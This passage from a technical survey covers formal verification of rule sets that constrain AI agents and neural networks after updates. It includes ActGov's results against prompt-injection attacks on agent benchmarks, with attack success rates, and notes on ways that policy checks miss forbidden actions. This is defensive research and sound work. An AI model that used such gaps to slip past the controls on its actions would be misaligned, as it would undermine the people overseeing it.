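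Groups caused the most trouble. Cedar lets teams belong to other teams, and a rule can test whether one team is inside another. The condition "team A is in team B, and team B is in team A" can never be true, because Cedar doesn't allow circular membership. A solver that isn't given this restriction will construct a circular arrangement and report a false alarm.

Fixing this with a formula that rules out any team being inside itself would make the problem undecidable, because the formula covers all possible teams. The solver may then time out or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues observed that any given rule refers to only finitely many entities, which are just A and B for the condition above. The membership relation only needs to be well behaved for those entities, and a finite list of simple formulas can require this. They proved that the resulting query is unsatisfiable exactly when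 the two conditions agree on every well-formed input.

Policy languages that let a solver compare versions exactly give up some expressiveness. Rego, a popular alternative, lets policy writers define their own hierarchies and how rules combine. It is based on Datalog, a logic language for which no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. A team that writes its policy in Rego can still test it, but shouldn't expect an exact comparison of versions.

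In 2024 the proof of soundness and completeness existed on paper. AWS has since written it in Lean, so a computer has checked it. The proof covers the compiler and a mathematical model of the language, but not the separate Rust program that decides live requests.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, run the Rust program and the model on millions of random policies and requests every day and compare the outputs. These comparisons and related random tests uncovered 21 bugs, six of them by comparing the Rust component that decides requests with its model. Work on the proofs had already exposed four more. The analysis of a Cedar policy is proved correct, but whether the running software behaves like the model is only tested on examples.

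They also explain that Cedar ignores any rule that raises an error during evaluation, for instance because the rule reads a field that the resource lacks. This matters for safety constraints because an ignored refusal could let a forbidden message through if some permission covers it, whereas an ignored permission only makes the policy stricter. Running the validator after each update rules out most such errors, and a solver query can look for the rest.

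### ActGov's finite records

The query that Zhang and colleagues use in ActGov has the same structure as the email agent's, with richer records. For each security assertion A, the solver searches for a record r and a decision v such that

Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

The first part restricts the search to legal records, as the formula for well-formed email addresses did. The second is true when policy P gives decision v on record r, and the third is true when this decision violates the assertion. A satisfying case reveals a gap or conflict in the rules, which are then revised. Once every such query is unsatisfiable and ActGov deploys the policy, the rules do not change while the agent works.

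The rules are layered. Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources the user's request calls for. Hard invariants apply to every task; one of them forbids overwriting a GitHub repository by force unless the task requires it. Procedural obligations send doubtful cases for approval or escalation. Some fields in a record summarize the agent's history, such as whether an earlier step read sensitive data, so a query about a single record can cover some constraints on the order of actions.

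Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. They used half of the attack cases to develop the rules and kept the other half for testing. During development, GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. In each cell below, the first figure is for the agent without a defence and the second is for the agent with ActGov.

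| Model | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% → 0% | 85.7% → 71.4% | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% → 0% | 85.7% → 73.5% | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 61.2% | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% |

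The completion figures are for tasks without an attack. Progent completed at most 21.7% of these tasks on AgentDyn. ActGov had an advantage in this comparison because its rules were developed on the other half of the same benchmark.

The AgentDyn test set has 280 attack cases, so 0.4% is one successful attack and 0.7% is two. These attacks succeeded against a policy for which the solver had found no counterexample. If every action passed through the check, then either no assertion covered the harmful action or the record of that action was wrong.

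The rules also transferred badly between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues developed a policy on AgentDojo and tested it on AgentDyn with DeepSeek-v4-pro. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. With a policy developed on AgentDyn and tested on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. Both policies had passed the solver check, which tests only for forbidden permissions and so will pass a policy that refuses nearly everything.

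### Bounds on both sides

A team can also use the solver to check that a policy still allows what people need. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, present a system that turns written requirements into a Cedar policy and checks it against two kinds of bound. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling is a set that it must not go beyond. With L for the union of the floors, U for the requests inside every ceiling and A(P) for the set the policy allows, the condition is

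L ⊆ A(P) ⊆ U.

For the email agent, the ceiling could be every event except 8. The floor could be the six events the staff need, 1 to 3 and 5 to 7, so the policy may either allow or refuse event 4. The approved-mail update satisfies both bounds. The external-mail update exceeds the ceiling because it allows event 8. Version 1 now fails too, because it refuses event 7, and a policy that refuses everything fails for the same reason.

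Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who shares an album. Her band members and the producer may download tracks that are not under embargo. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule by hand, the solver returned a counterexample in which a producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar passes such a counterexample to the language model that writes the policy and instructs it to tighten the rules. If a floor fails, AutoCedar instructs the model to loosen them.

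AutoCedar's feedback seems to help. On 100 test tasks with fixed bounds, GPT-5.5 produced a passing policy for 85 when given only the schema and the requirements, for 94 when it could also revise its policy using the raw output of Cedar's tools, and for all 100 with AutoCedar's full feedback. On the whole benchmark of 221 tasks, AutoCedar found a passing policy for every task with each of two models.

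### When a full re-check is cheap enough

Cutler and colleagues timed the comparison of whole policies on three example applications. They rewrote each policy without changing its meaning, then had the compiler and the solver confirm the equivalence. These are the median times over 50 runs, in milliseconds:

| Application | Encoding | Solving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing, modelled on Google Drive | 16.4 | 28.9 | 45.3 |
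| Code repositories, modelled on GitHub | 27.1 | 33.8 | 60.9 |
| TinyTodo | 52.2 | 67.4 | 119.6 |

Faulty rewrites took slightly longer, up to 133.5 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues report no solving times for ActGov, but its solver runs only before deployment, so it doesn't delay the agent's actions.

Vatsa and colleagues' entire loop, including the language model's calls, took an average of 8.9 seconds per task with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 24.6 seconds with GPT-5.5, so the checks alone must have taken less time. The largest set they mention has 79 checks, for a system that manages conference papers. If each check took as long as the TinyTodo comparison, the whole set would finish in about ten seconds.

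At these speeds, a team that changes its rules once a day, or even once per task, can rerun the entire check, so it has little reason to work out which earlier results still hold after an update. A full re-check also avoids the risk of keeping an old result because of a faulty argument.

AutoCedar stores each requirement as a small condition that a reviewer has approved. If the reviewer later decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this particular album, AutoCedar sends just that condition back for rewriting and approval. The other approvals stand, which saves expensive reviewer time, but the solver checks the new policy against all of the conditions again.

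The timings come from small applications and are weak evidence of how long checks would take on policies with thousands of rules. Even a decidable encoding can produce queries that run for hours. Reuse becomes attractive in those cases, and also when the constraint concerns long sequences of actions or the controller is a neural network.

### Constraints nobody wrote and fields nobody modelled

The main objection to using a solver to check a changed rule set is that it checks only the query it is given. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that if a reviewer approves the wrong condition in their system, the solver will check the wrong boundary.

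They also measured how often this happens. They wrote 200 reference policies, had a language model describe each one in ordinary prose, and gave AutoCedar the prose and the schema. AutoCedar completed 197 policies, all of which passed the solver's checks, but only 178 allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. The other 19, almost one in ten, were wrong because the bounds were wrong.

Of the 19 errors, 17 were dangerous because the floor included requests that the reference policy refuses, so AutoCedar could pass its own check only by allowing them. The prose requirements were also more explicit than real ones tend to be. AutoCedar still did better than the same model writing policies directly, which matched the reference in 132 of the 200 cases.

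A constraint can also be so badly written that every policy satisfies it. If somebody encodes the forbidden message as confidential, external *and* internal, no event fits that description, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable" even for the external-mail update. A quick precaution is to run the forbidden condition through the solver without the policy and check that at least one event satisfies it. AutoCedar similarly rejects any condition that allows no requests or all of them.

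Comparing the new policy with the old one, as Progent does, also covers unwritten constraints that the old policy satisfied, but only while the schema stays the same. Cutler and colleagues describe two GitHub-style rules, each permitting one named action, that a developer merges into a single rule that lists both actions. The two versions are equivalent until somebody adds a new action to the schema as a subtype of one of the listed actions. The merged rule then covers the new action, but the separate rules do not. A schema change therefore calls for a new check even if no rule has changed.

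Missing fields are harder to deal with, because comparing versions does not reveal them either. In the album example, a model could give each user a text field for their role and let anyone with the role "band member" download the tracks. Members of every other band would then have access too. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this mistake, so the reviewer has to catch it in the schema. In another experiment, they derived 316 requests from the published requirements of three real systems. The schemas that AutoCedar generated could not express 46 of them, and its policies decided 268 of the other 270 correctly.

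AutoCedar also builds bounds only for actions that the requirements mention. If a rule in the finished policy permits some other action, no check against the bounds will reject it.

The approved-mail update has a gap of this kind. Its approval field records whether the conversation contains an approval, but not what the approval was for. Suppose a manager approves sending a brochure to a customer and the agent attaches a confidential contract instead. The parser correctly records confidential data, an external recipient and an approval. This is event 7, so the policy allows it, and the proof that event 8 never goes out remains valid. The solver can't find the problem until somebody adds a fourth field for whether the approval covers this document and rewrites the constraint to require that it does. The same query then returns a counterexample in which confidential data goes to an external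 recipient with an approval for a different document.

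## Reusing earlier results for rules and finite-state plans

A claim proved about the old version also holds for the new version if every fact the proof relied on is still true. These facts may include certain rules, the list of fields and the engine's default decision. If the update changed one of them, the claim may still be true, but the old proof no longer shows that it is. In practice, the hard part is identifying all of these facts.

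The crudest approach is to put everything in D and reuse a result only when all the inputs are identical. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes something close to this for an in-car voice assistant. A language model compiles the written policy into typed rules, and the system stores them under a hash of the policy text, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. Any edit therefore forces a new compilation.

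However, their compiler takes the car's list of tools as input along with the policy text, and fits the rules to those tools. One compiled rule calls `open_close_window` for every window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. If a software update renamed that tool, the policy text and its hash would stay the same, but rules stored before the update would call a tool that no longer exists. A safe fingerprint therefore has to cover the policy text, the tool list and the model that compiles the rules.

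### Checking a new rule for conflicts

Conflicts are the easiest case because whether two rules conflict depends only on those two rules. In Nguyen and colleagues' rule language, a condition is a list of requirements on fields, and every requirement must hold, so a program can compare two rules field by field. For example, R1 and R3 of the email policy can't conflict because the data field can't be both public and confidential.

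A policy with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 19,900 pairs for 200 rules and 20,100 for 201. A team that has checked 200 rules and adds one more can keep all 19,900 results and check only the 200 pairs that include the new rule. Usually it needs even fewer, because two rules with the same decision never conflict. If 120 of the old rules allow and 80 refuse, a new refusal needs 120 comparisons. The same counting works for the other edits that Nguyen and colleagues' system can make:

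| Edit to a checked policy of 200 rules | New comparisons, at most |
|---|---|
| Add a rule | 200 |
| Delete a rule | 0 |
| Rewrite a rule | 199 |
| Split a rule into two | 399 |
| Merge two rules into one | 198 |

These results also depend on which values each field can take. Suppose one rule allows all data not marked "confidential", and another refuses all data not marked "public". If those are the only two values, no event matches both rules. If the team adds a third value, "restricted", both rules apply to restricted data, and the policy has a conflict even though no rule changed.

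A policy without conflicts can still be unsafe. The external-mail update from the previous section can't have a conflict because it contains only permissions, but it still releases event 8.

### Two safe edits that are unsafe together

Whether a policy refuses event 8 depends on the whole rule set, so two edits that each pass verification separately may fail together. Suppose two colleagues each start from version 1 of the email policy. One deletes R3 to tidy up, because the default refusal already stops confidential mail to outsiders. The other adds R6, which allows every external recipient, and relies on R3 to stop confidential messages. Each runs the solver on their own edited policy and finds no counterexample.

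| Policy | Permissions that match event 8 | Refusals that match event 8 | Decision on event 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | none | R3 | refuse |
| Version 1 without R3 | none | none | refuse, by default |
| Version 1 with R6 | R6 | R3 | refuse |
| Both edits | R6 | none | allow |

Both solver runs were correct. Neither edit changes the set of allowed events when applied to version 1, so each counts as a narrowing, and a system that automatically accepts narrowings would accept either one. But the check on the deletion depended on no permission matching event 8, and R6 matches it. The check on R6 depended on R3, which the deletion removes.

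The team therefore has to check each edit against the policy version in force when it applies the edit. It can record which version a solver run used and repeat the run if the policy has changed since. Progent's comparison of allowed sets also detects the problem if it uses the current policy as its baseline. Once R3 has been removed, adding R6 newly allows events 7 and 8, so the comparison reports an expansion.

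Another option is to set a stricter condition for each edit, so that separately checked edits are always safe to combine. Suppose the team bans any permission that matches event 8, even if a refusal would block the event. This condition applies to each rule separately, so if every permission meets it, the policy refuses event 8 under any combination of edits, provided the default stays the same. R1, R2 and R5 meet the condition. R6 doesn't, so the second colleague's edit fails even though it would have been harmless on its own. Besides causing false alarms like this one, the condition rules out a common way of writing policies, in which a broad permission comes first and refusals make exceptions to it. A team that wants to keep that style can put a refusal of event 8 in a fixed layer that ordinary edits can't change, as Progent allows, and then add permissions freely.

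### What a solver can keep between queries

Solvers can also reuse their own intermediate work. A SAT solver decides whether a formula made of true-or-false variables can be satisfied, and many SMT solvers contain one. The SAT solver's input is a set of clauses, each listing alternatives of which at least one must be true. When the search reaches a dead end, the solver works out which combination of choices caused it and adds a learned clause that rules out that combination. Learned clauses follow logically from the original ones, so they don't change the answer, but they keep the solver from reaching the same dead end again.

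If a later query only adds clauses, everything the solver has learned still follows. *Tarmo* (2009), which describes a framework for running such searches in parallel, notes that what the solver has learned may no longer follow once a clause is removed.

The email policy shows how badly it can fail. Suppose all of the team's queries concern external mail, so x is a permanent clause. An allowed event can't match a refusal, so R3 contributes the clause (¬c ∨ ¬x). The solver learns ¬c from these two clauses, which means that no allowed external message is confidential. The team then deletes R3 and adds R6. If the solver still has ¬c when the team asks about event 8, in which c is true, it finds a contradiction and returns "unsatisfiable". The team would take this as proof that the external-mail update is safe.

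*Incremental QBF Solving* (2014), which deals with formulas that also contain quantifiers, gives the rule that prevents this: the solver must discard a learned clause if its derivation depends on a deleted clause. Finding those learned clauses takes bookkeeping, and Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Deeply Optimizing the SAT Solver for the IC3 Algorithm*, note that most leading solvers don't support direct removal for this reason. The usual workaround is to give each removable clause a switch, called an activation variable. R3's clause becomes

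(¬c ∨ ¬x ∨ s),

where s appears nowhere else in the original formula. While R3 is in force, the solver works under the temporary assumption that s is false, so the clause has its usual effect. But the solver now learns (¬c ∨ s) where it previously learned ¬c, because no clause lets it eliminate s. To delete R3, the team makes s permanently true. This satisfies R3's clause and everything the solver derived from it, so none of them restricts the search any more. Learned clauses that don't contain s stay in use.

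Switches also show what a result depends on. *A Single-Instance Incremental SAT Formulation of Proof- and Counterexample-Based Abstraction* (2010) describes a solver that, when the answer is "unsatisfiable", also returns the assumptions its proof used. Suppose version 1 has one switch for R3 and another for the clause that says some permission applies. Either clause alone rules out event 8, so the proof may need only one switch. If the solver returns R3's switch, the team can change the permissions freely as long as R3 remains. If it returns the permissions' switch, the team can delete R3 but can't add a permission without another check. Each of the two colleagues' edits is compatible with one of these proofs, but neither proof is compatible with both edits.

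A new refusal rule adds a clause requiring that the refusal not apply. A new permission rule instead weakens the existing clause requiring that some permission apply, because it adds an alternative to that clause. For the solver, this amounts to replacing the old clause with a looser one. Learned clauses therefore carry over without any tracking when the new query is at least as strict as the old one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that this condition is also sufficient for reuse across queries about an unchanged neural network.

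Simplifying a formula requires the same care. In an example from *Backtrackable Inprocessing* (2026), with the letters changed, the formula contains the clauses (p ∨ q ∨ r) and (t ∨ q ∨ r). While the solver assumes that p is false, the first clause reduces to (q ∨ r), which makes the second redundant, so the solver can save time by removing it. The solver has to restore the second clause once it gives up that assumption.

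SMT solvers usually offer a simpler mechanism, a stack. The user pushes constraints onto it and pops the most recent ones first, so removing an older rule means popping everything added after it. Reuse doesn't always save time. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) cites an earlier finding that some SMT solvers, including Z3, ran slower incrementally than from scratch. That may no longer hold for current versions, but a team whose full check takes a tenth of a second would gain little from testing whether incremental solving is faster.

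The benefit is much greater when a tool makes a very large number of related queries. IC3 is a model-checking algorithm that breaks its search into small SAT queries. On the benchmarks of two hardware verification competitions, Su and colleagues counted an average of more than 200,000 queries per model, most of which took about a millisecond. Many queries need a clause that applies only once. Giving each of these clauses its own switch slows the solver down, so IC3 programs periodically restart it and lose everything it has learned. Su and colleagues built a solver that reuses a single switch and needs no restarts. It made IC3 3.61 times faster on average than a version based on the older solver MiniSat, although two other optimizations contributed to the speedup.

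When IC3 succeeds, it also leaves behind something that a team can use after an update. It proves a constraint C by finding an inductive invariant, which is a condition INV on the system's states that satisfies

I ⇒ INV, INV ∧ T ⇒ INV′, INV ⇒ C.

I describes the initial states, T describes the possible steps, and INV′ is INV applied to the state after one step. In words, the system starts inside INV, no step leaves it, and every state inside it satisfies C.

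After an update, the team can test the old INV against the new I and T with three solver queries and no search. If all three implications hold, the new version satisfies C. The team doesn't need to know what changed, because the queries concern the new version itself. If any implication fails, C may still hold, but proving it will take a different invariant.

### Searching part of a plan again

Deleting an arrow from a finite-state plan, or an action from an arrow's condition, needs no new check, as explained earlier. For other edits, Gordon developed algorithms that search only part of the plan again. They all assume that the old plan satisfied the constraint.

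A full check of an invariance constraint starts at the initial states, follows every arrow, marks each state it visits and reports any forbidden action. If an edit changes where action b leads from state v, nothing that can happen before the agent takes b in v has changed, so the incremental search starts at v, takes only b and continues from there. If the old search never reached v, no new search is needed. The new search can also stop at any state the old search visited, because the old search already tested everything that can follow, so it explores only the part of the plan that the edit made reachable.

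This last shortcut doesn't work for response constraints. A state that was harmless before may now follow an unanswered trigger, so the algorithm has to search everything downstream of the edit again.

Teams of agents with separate plans need an extra step, because the check runs on a joint plan whose states are combinations of the individual agents' states. Gordon's larger experiments had three agents with 45 states each and 12 joint actions, so the table for the joint plan had 45³ × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. A change to one action in one state of one agent's plan affects at most 45² = 2,025 of them. She made such changes at random and averaged the times over 30 runs:

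| Step | From scratch | Incremental | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the joint plan for an invariance constraint | 0.193 s | 0.0006 s | about 310 times |
| Check an invariance constraint | 0.212 s | 0.0005 s | about 400 times |
| Check a response constraint | 0.183 s | 0.091 s | about 2 times |

In the worst case, the incremental search takes as long as the full one. A single new arrow can let the agent reach a large region that it couldn't reach before, and the search then has to cover all of it. For an invariance constraint, the worst-case time for both searches is proportional to the number of joint states multiplied by the number of actions.

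Gordon claims soundness for invariance constraints and for constraints that look forward in time, such as "a response follows every trigger". She excludes constraints that look backward, such as "q happened before every p". The online shop's rule looks backward, because its agent must identify a customer before reading an order. The shop could run the full check, or add a field to the plan's states that records whether the agent has identified the customer. The rule then becomes an invariance constraint, because it forbids reading an order while the field is "no".

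### The half-billion-fold speed-up

Gordon's fastest algorithms, which do no searching, apply when the agent generalizes an existing arrow by adding actions to its condition. For an invariance constraint, the algorithm only checks whether any added action is forbidden. The check is always correct, and on 45-state plans it took about 2 microseconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a full search.

The test for a response constraint □(p → ◇q) has two parts:

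- No added action may be a trigger.
- If every old action on the arrow is a response, every added action must be a response too.

The second part is needed because the plan might depend on this arrow for its response. If some old action b on the arrow isn't a response, the plan can't depend on the arrow for one. Replacing each use of an added action on this arrow with b turns any run of the new plan into a run of the old plan, where a response follows every trigger. None of those responses is a substituted b, so they all occur in the new run too. The added actions include no triggers, so the new run satisfies the constraint.

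On 45-state plans, this test took 6 microseconds and the full check took 2,870 seconds, a ratio of almost half a billion. Much of that ratio is due to the full check being slow, because it searched for every violation, finding an average of 12,553 per run, and ran a second search each time it reached a state that might belong to a forbidden loop. A full check that stopped at the first violation would presumably have avoided most of the 2,870 seconds. In the experiment described above, where none of the random edits caused a violation, the full search for response constraints took only 0.18 seconds on plans of the same size, about 30,000 times as long as the quick test.

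The quick test also rejects many good edits. On 45-state plans, it raised an alarm in 73% of the runs and a false alarm in 50%, so roughly two-thirds of the alarms were false. Gordon responds that an agent could try a long series of edits in the time one full check takes. This makes sense for her agents, which evolve their plans by random changes and can take any edit that passes, but it is little help to a team that needs one particular edit. She also suggests running the full search after an alarm, which removes the false alarms and keeps the speed whenever the quick test passes.

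The test also works only for a single plan or for a joint plan that all the agents share. If agents keep separate plans, adding an action to an arrow in one plan can create a new arrow in the joint plan. The proof then fails because there is no old action b to substitute. Gordon's incremental search would still apply, but it saved little time when violations were common. On the same edits that gave the half-billion figure, it took 2,424 seconds, which was not significantly different, statistically, from 2,870 seconds.

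The speed-up is therefore unlikely to appear elsewhere, but the design is still useful. It first checks a condition that is quick to test and sufficient for safety, and runs the slow search only if that condition fails. The email team could use its ban on permissions that match event 8 as the quick check, with the solver as the fallback.

### Other incremental model checkers

Incremental model checking began with software that people edit. Gordon describes an earlier method by Sokolsky and Smolka (1994), which handles arrows added to or deleted from a model. It uses constraints written in the modal mu-calculus, a logic that can express both "this never happens" and "this eventually happens". The checker estimates which states satisfy a constraint and refines the estimate until it stops changing. In the worst case, it also takes as much computation as a full re-check, although it did well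 in tests. It works on a single model, so it doesn't cover a team in which one agent changes its own plan.

Sekar, Lin and Ramakrishnan (1994) convert rule sets into finite-state plans and look for a mapping from the new plan and constraint to the old ones. If they find a suitable mapping, a theorem guarantees that the edit is safe. Gordon thinks this search is likely to need a lot of computation, and Sekar et al. do not analyze how much.

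Other constraints limit a probability, which can change while the system runs even if nobody edits anything. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) lists parametric, incremental and caching techniques as ways to reduce the computation needed to check these limits at run time. Caching stores the results of earlier checks, and incremental techniques reuse results from parts of the model that haven't changed.

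A parametric technique derives a formula once and then only inserts new numbers. Suppose the mail server fails with probability f, independently on each attempt, and the email agent retries once. The message is then sent with probability 1 − f², which is 0.99 when f is 0.1 and 0.96 when f is 0.2. A requirement of at least 0.95 holds until f exceeds about 0.224, and finding this limit doesn't involve rerunning a model checker. The formula is valid only while the steps stay the same, so an update that removes the retry would need a new formula.

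### What a check on many environments covers

Arya and colleagues also test reusing a whole set of rules in new environments. In their main example, a robot must visit three goals in order on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. The robot moves as intended 70% of the time and otherwise slides to its left or right with equal probability. It must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on the way there with probability at least 0.7. A language model writes an ordered list of rules specifying which moves are allowed in each situation.

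PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then calculates the worst result that any choice of allowed moves could produce. If that result meets every requirement, so does any controller that stays within the rule list, even one that remembers the past or chooses at random. This guarantee holds only for the map that PRISM checked.

For this reason, their system checks again before every run. It builds a model of the new map and uses PRISM to verify the current rule list on it. If the list fails, the system tries the others in its library, and if they fail too, it prompts the language model for a new one. In one illustration, a stored list reaches the second goal before the third with probability 0.793 in the worst case, below the required 0.8. The newly written list achieves 0.822 on the same map. If it had failed as well, the system would have postponed the run.

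Passing on the maps used for writing a list was an unreliable sign of success on new ones. These are the average shares of environments on which PRISM verified the lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5:

| Task | Environments used for writing the list | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Grids with random obstacles | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Grids that share a layout pattern | 100% | 89.4% |
| Pac-Man | 100% | 0% |
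| Mars rover resource arbiter | 100% | 100% |

On grids that share a layout pattern, every list passed on all the maps it was written for and failed on about one new map in ten. The Pac-Man lists had to keep the probability of being caught at or below 0.56. They did so in games of 14 to 18 steps, but none did in any game longer than 20 steps, including the test games of 50 and 100 steps. Even the best possible controller beats the limit by only 0.009 at 50 steps, so a list could fail there without being poor. Still, passing every short game did not show that a list would pass long ones.

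Repeating the check is still much faster than starting again. Verifying a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took 808. Computing a separate controller for a single grid took 15 to 103 times as long as verifying a stored list on it. A list for grids that share a layout pattern made up for the time spent writing it after about nine 10 × 10 maps or three 14 × 14 maps. Over three planned sequences with 36 runs in total, stored lists were enough for 30 or 31 runs, depending on the starting library. Writing new lists when necessary raised this to 34 or 35, and the system put off the rest.

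Arya and colleagues assume that the model of each environment is exact. If the real robot slips more often than it does in the model, the calculated probabilities no longer apply, even on a map that PRISM has verified.

A company faces a similar choice if several offices share one email policy but each has its own directory of internal addresses. It can run the solver once for each directory, but each result then covers only one office, and a change to a directory requires a new run. Or it can treat the directory as an unknown, as Cedar's compiler does with stored data about users. The solver then searches for a counterexample across all possible directories, and a single "unsatisfiable" result covers every office, including any that open later.

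## Reusing proofs when a neural network changes

Retraining or compressing a neural network usually changes almost every weight slightly. Incremental solvers work well when somebody adds or deletes a rule, but for a retrained or compressed network, nearly every formula in the old proof contains outdated numbers, so the proof's conclusions don't automatically carry over. A team can still reuse the way the old proof divided the problem into cases, or the margin by which the constraint held.

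If the constraint changes but the network stays the same, the old formulas still describe the network correctly. However, many of the verifier's conclusions also depended on the old constraint, and these may not hold under the new one.

### Branch and bound

A safety constraint for a neural network usually has the form "every input in this region produces an output with this property". Most of the methods below apply to networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

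Suppose a tiny network controls a vehicle's speed. Its input x is the vehicle's sideways offset in its lane, from −1 to 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The output y is the vehicle's speed, and the constraint is that the vehicle never reverses, which means y ≥ 0. The constraint holds because the lowest speed is 0.5, at the edges of the lane.

A verifier can't check every x, so it calculates bounds. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, which gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove the constraint because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

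Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem on a ReLU. If x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y ≥ 0.5. If x < 0, then h₁ = 0 and y ≥ 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the constraint holds. The original problem and the two cases form a tree, with the original problem at the root and the cases as leaves. The verifier ran one bound computation for each of the three nodes.

On a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample. Once it has split on every ReLU, the network is linear within each case, and a suitable method gives exact bounds. Branch and bound is therefore complete, meaning it always reaches the right answer given enough time. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most cases after a few splits. Verifiers use a heuristic to choose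 which ReLU to split next.

### Starting from the old tree

In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) introduced IVAN, which reuses this tree after the weights change. They observed that a network and a slightly altered version of it tend to need similar splits. The updated network must have the same architecture, so that each ReLU in the old tree has a counterpart in the new network.

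Each split replaces one leaf with two, so a tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes. A proof with 8 leaves therefore has 15 nodes, and finding it from scratch takes 15 bound computations. Seven of these were inconclusive, so the verifier split those cases. IVAN assumes that they would be inconclusive again and starts from the leaves. If all the leaves still hold, it needs only 8 computations. If two fail and one more split settles each, it needs 12, while building the same tree from scratch would take 19.

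The new proof doesn't depend on the old one being correct. The number entering a ReLU is either negative or not, whatever the weights are, so the tree's leaves cover every input for any network with that architecture. IVAN computes all the bounds again with the new weights, so a poor tree can waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

Suppose compression changes the vehicle's speed to y = 1.5 − 1.1h₁ − 0.9h₂. The bounds at the two leaves become 0.4 and 0.6, which proves the constraint with two computations instead of three. If the weight on h₁ had changed to −1.6, the bound for x ≥ 0 would be −0.1, and x = 1 would be a real counterexample.

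The new search also remains complete. If the bounds at a leaf are inconclusive, IVAN keeps splitting it as usual, and the splitting must end because the network has finitely many ReLUs. Ugare and colleagues prove that the algorithm accepts an updated network only if the constraint holds, and that it always finishes with a proof if it does.

### Pruning and reordering the splits

Starting from the leaves saves slightly less than half of the bound computations. IVAN saves more by removing splits that achieved little in the old proof. It scores each split by the smaller of the two increases in the lower bound from the node to its children. For example, if a node's bound was −7 and its children's bounds were −6.8 and −2, the split's score is 0.2.

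If the score is at or below a threshold θ, IVAN removes the split. It attaches the subtree below the child whose bound was closer to the parent's, here the one at −6.8, to the parent and discards the other subtree. The remaining splits now apply to every input in the parent's case, so the leaves still cover all of those inputs. Each leaf makes one fewer assumption, so the bounds may be looser, and if they are, IVAN has to split again. If IVAN removes the top split from a balanced tree with 8 leaves, 4 remain, so the new proof could take as few as 4 computations.

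The old scores also guide any new splits. If H is the usual heuristic's score for a ReLU, and H_obs is the average score of the old splits on it, IVAN ranks the ReLUs by

α·H + (1 − α)·(H_obs − θ),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the usual heuristic keeps. In a small example by Ugare and colleagues, verifying the updated network takes 9 bound computations from scratch, 5 from the old leaves, 5 from scratch with the new ranking, and 3 from the pruned tree.

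### How large a change IVAN can handle

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. The constraint was local robustness, meaning that small changes to an image's pixels never change the class the network assigns. They first compressed the networks by storing the weights as 16-bit or 8-bit integers. Then, as a stress test, they changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives IVAN's speed-up over verification from scratch, so a figure below 1 means IVAN was slower.

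| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

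The gains shrink as the change grows, because the new network needs different splits. With a 10% change, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2% change larger overall than compression or fine-tuning normally causes. But they did not test fine-tuning, and a network retrained from new random weights could differ far more.

IVAN saved the most time on the hardest problems. One took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, which pruned a tree of 345 nodes to one with 14 leaves. It saved little or no time on 83 easy problems on the same network, but those took only about 16 seconds in total. IVAN also solved every problem that the ordinary verifier solved within the time limit, plus a few more.

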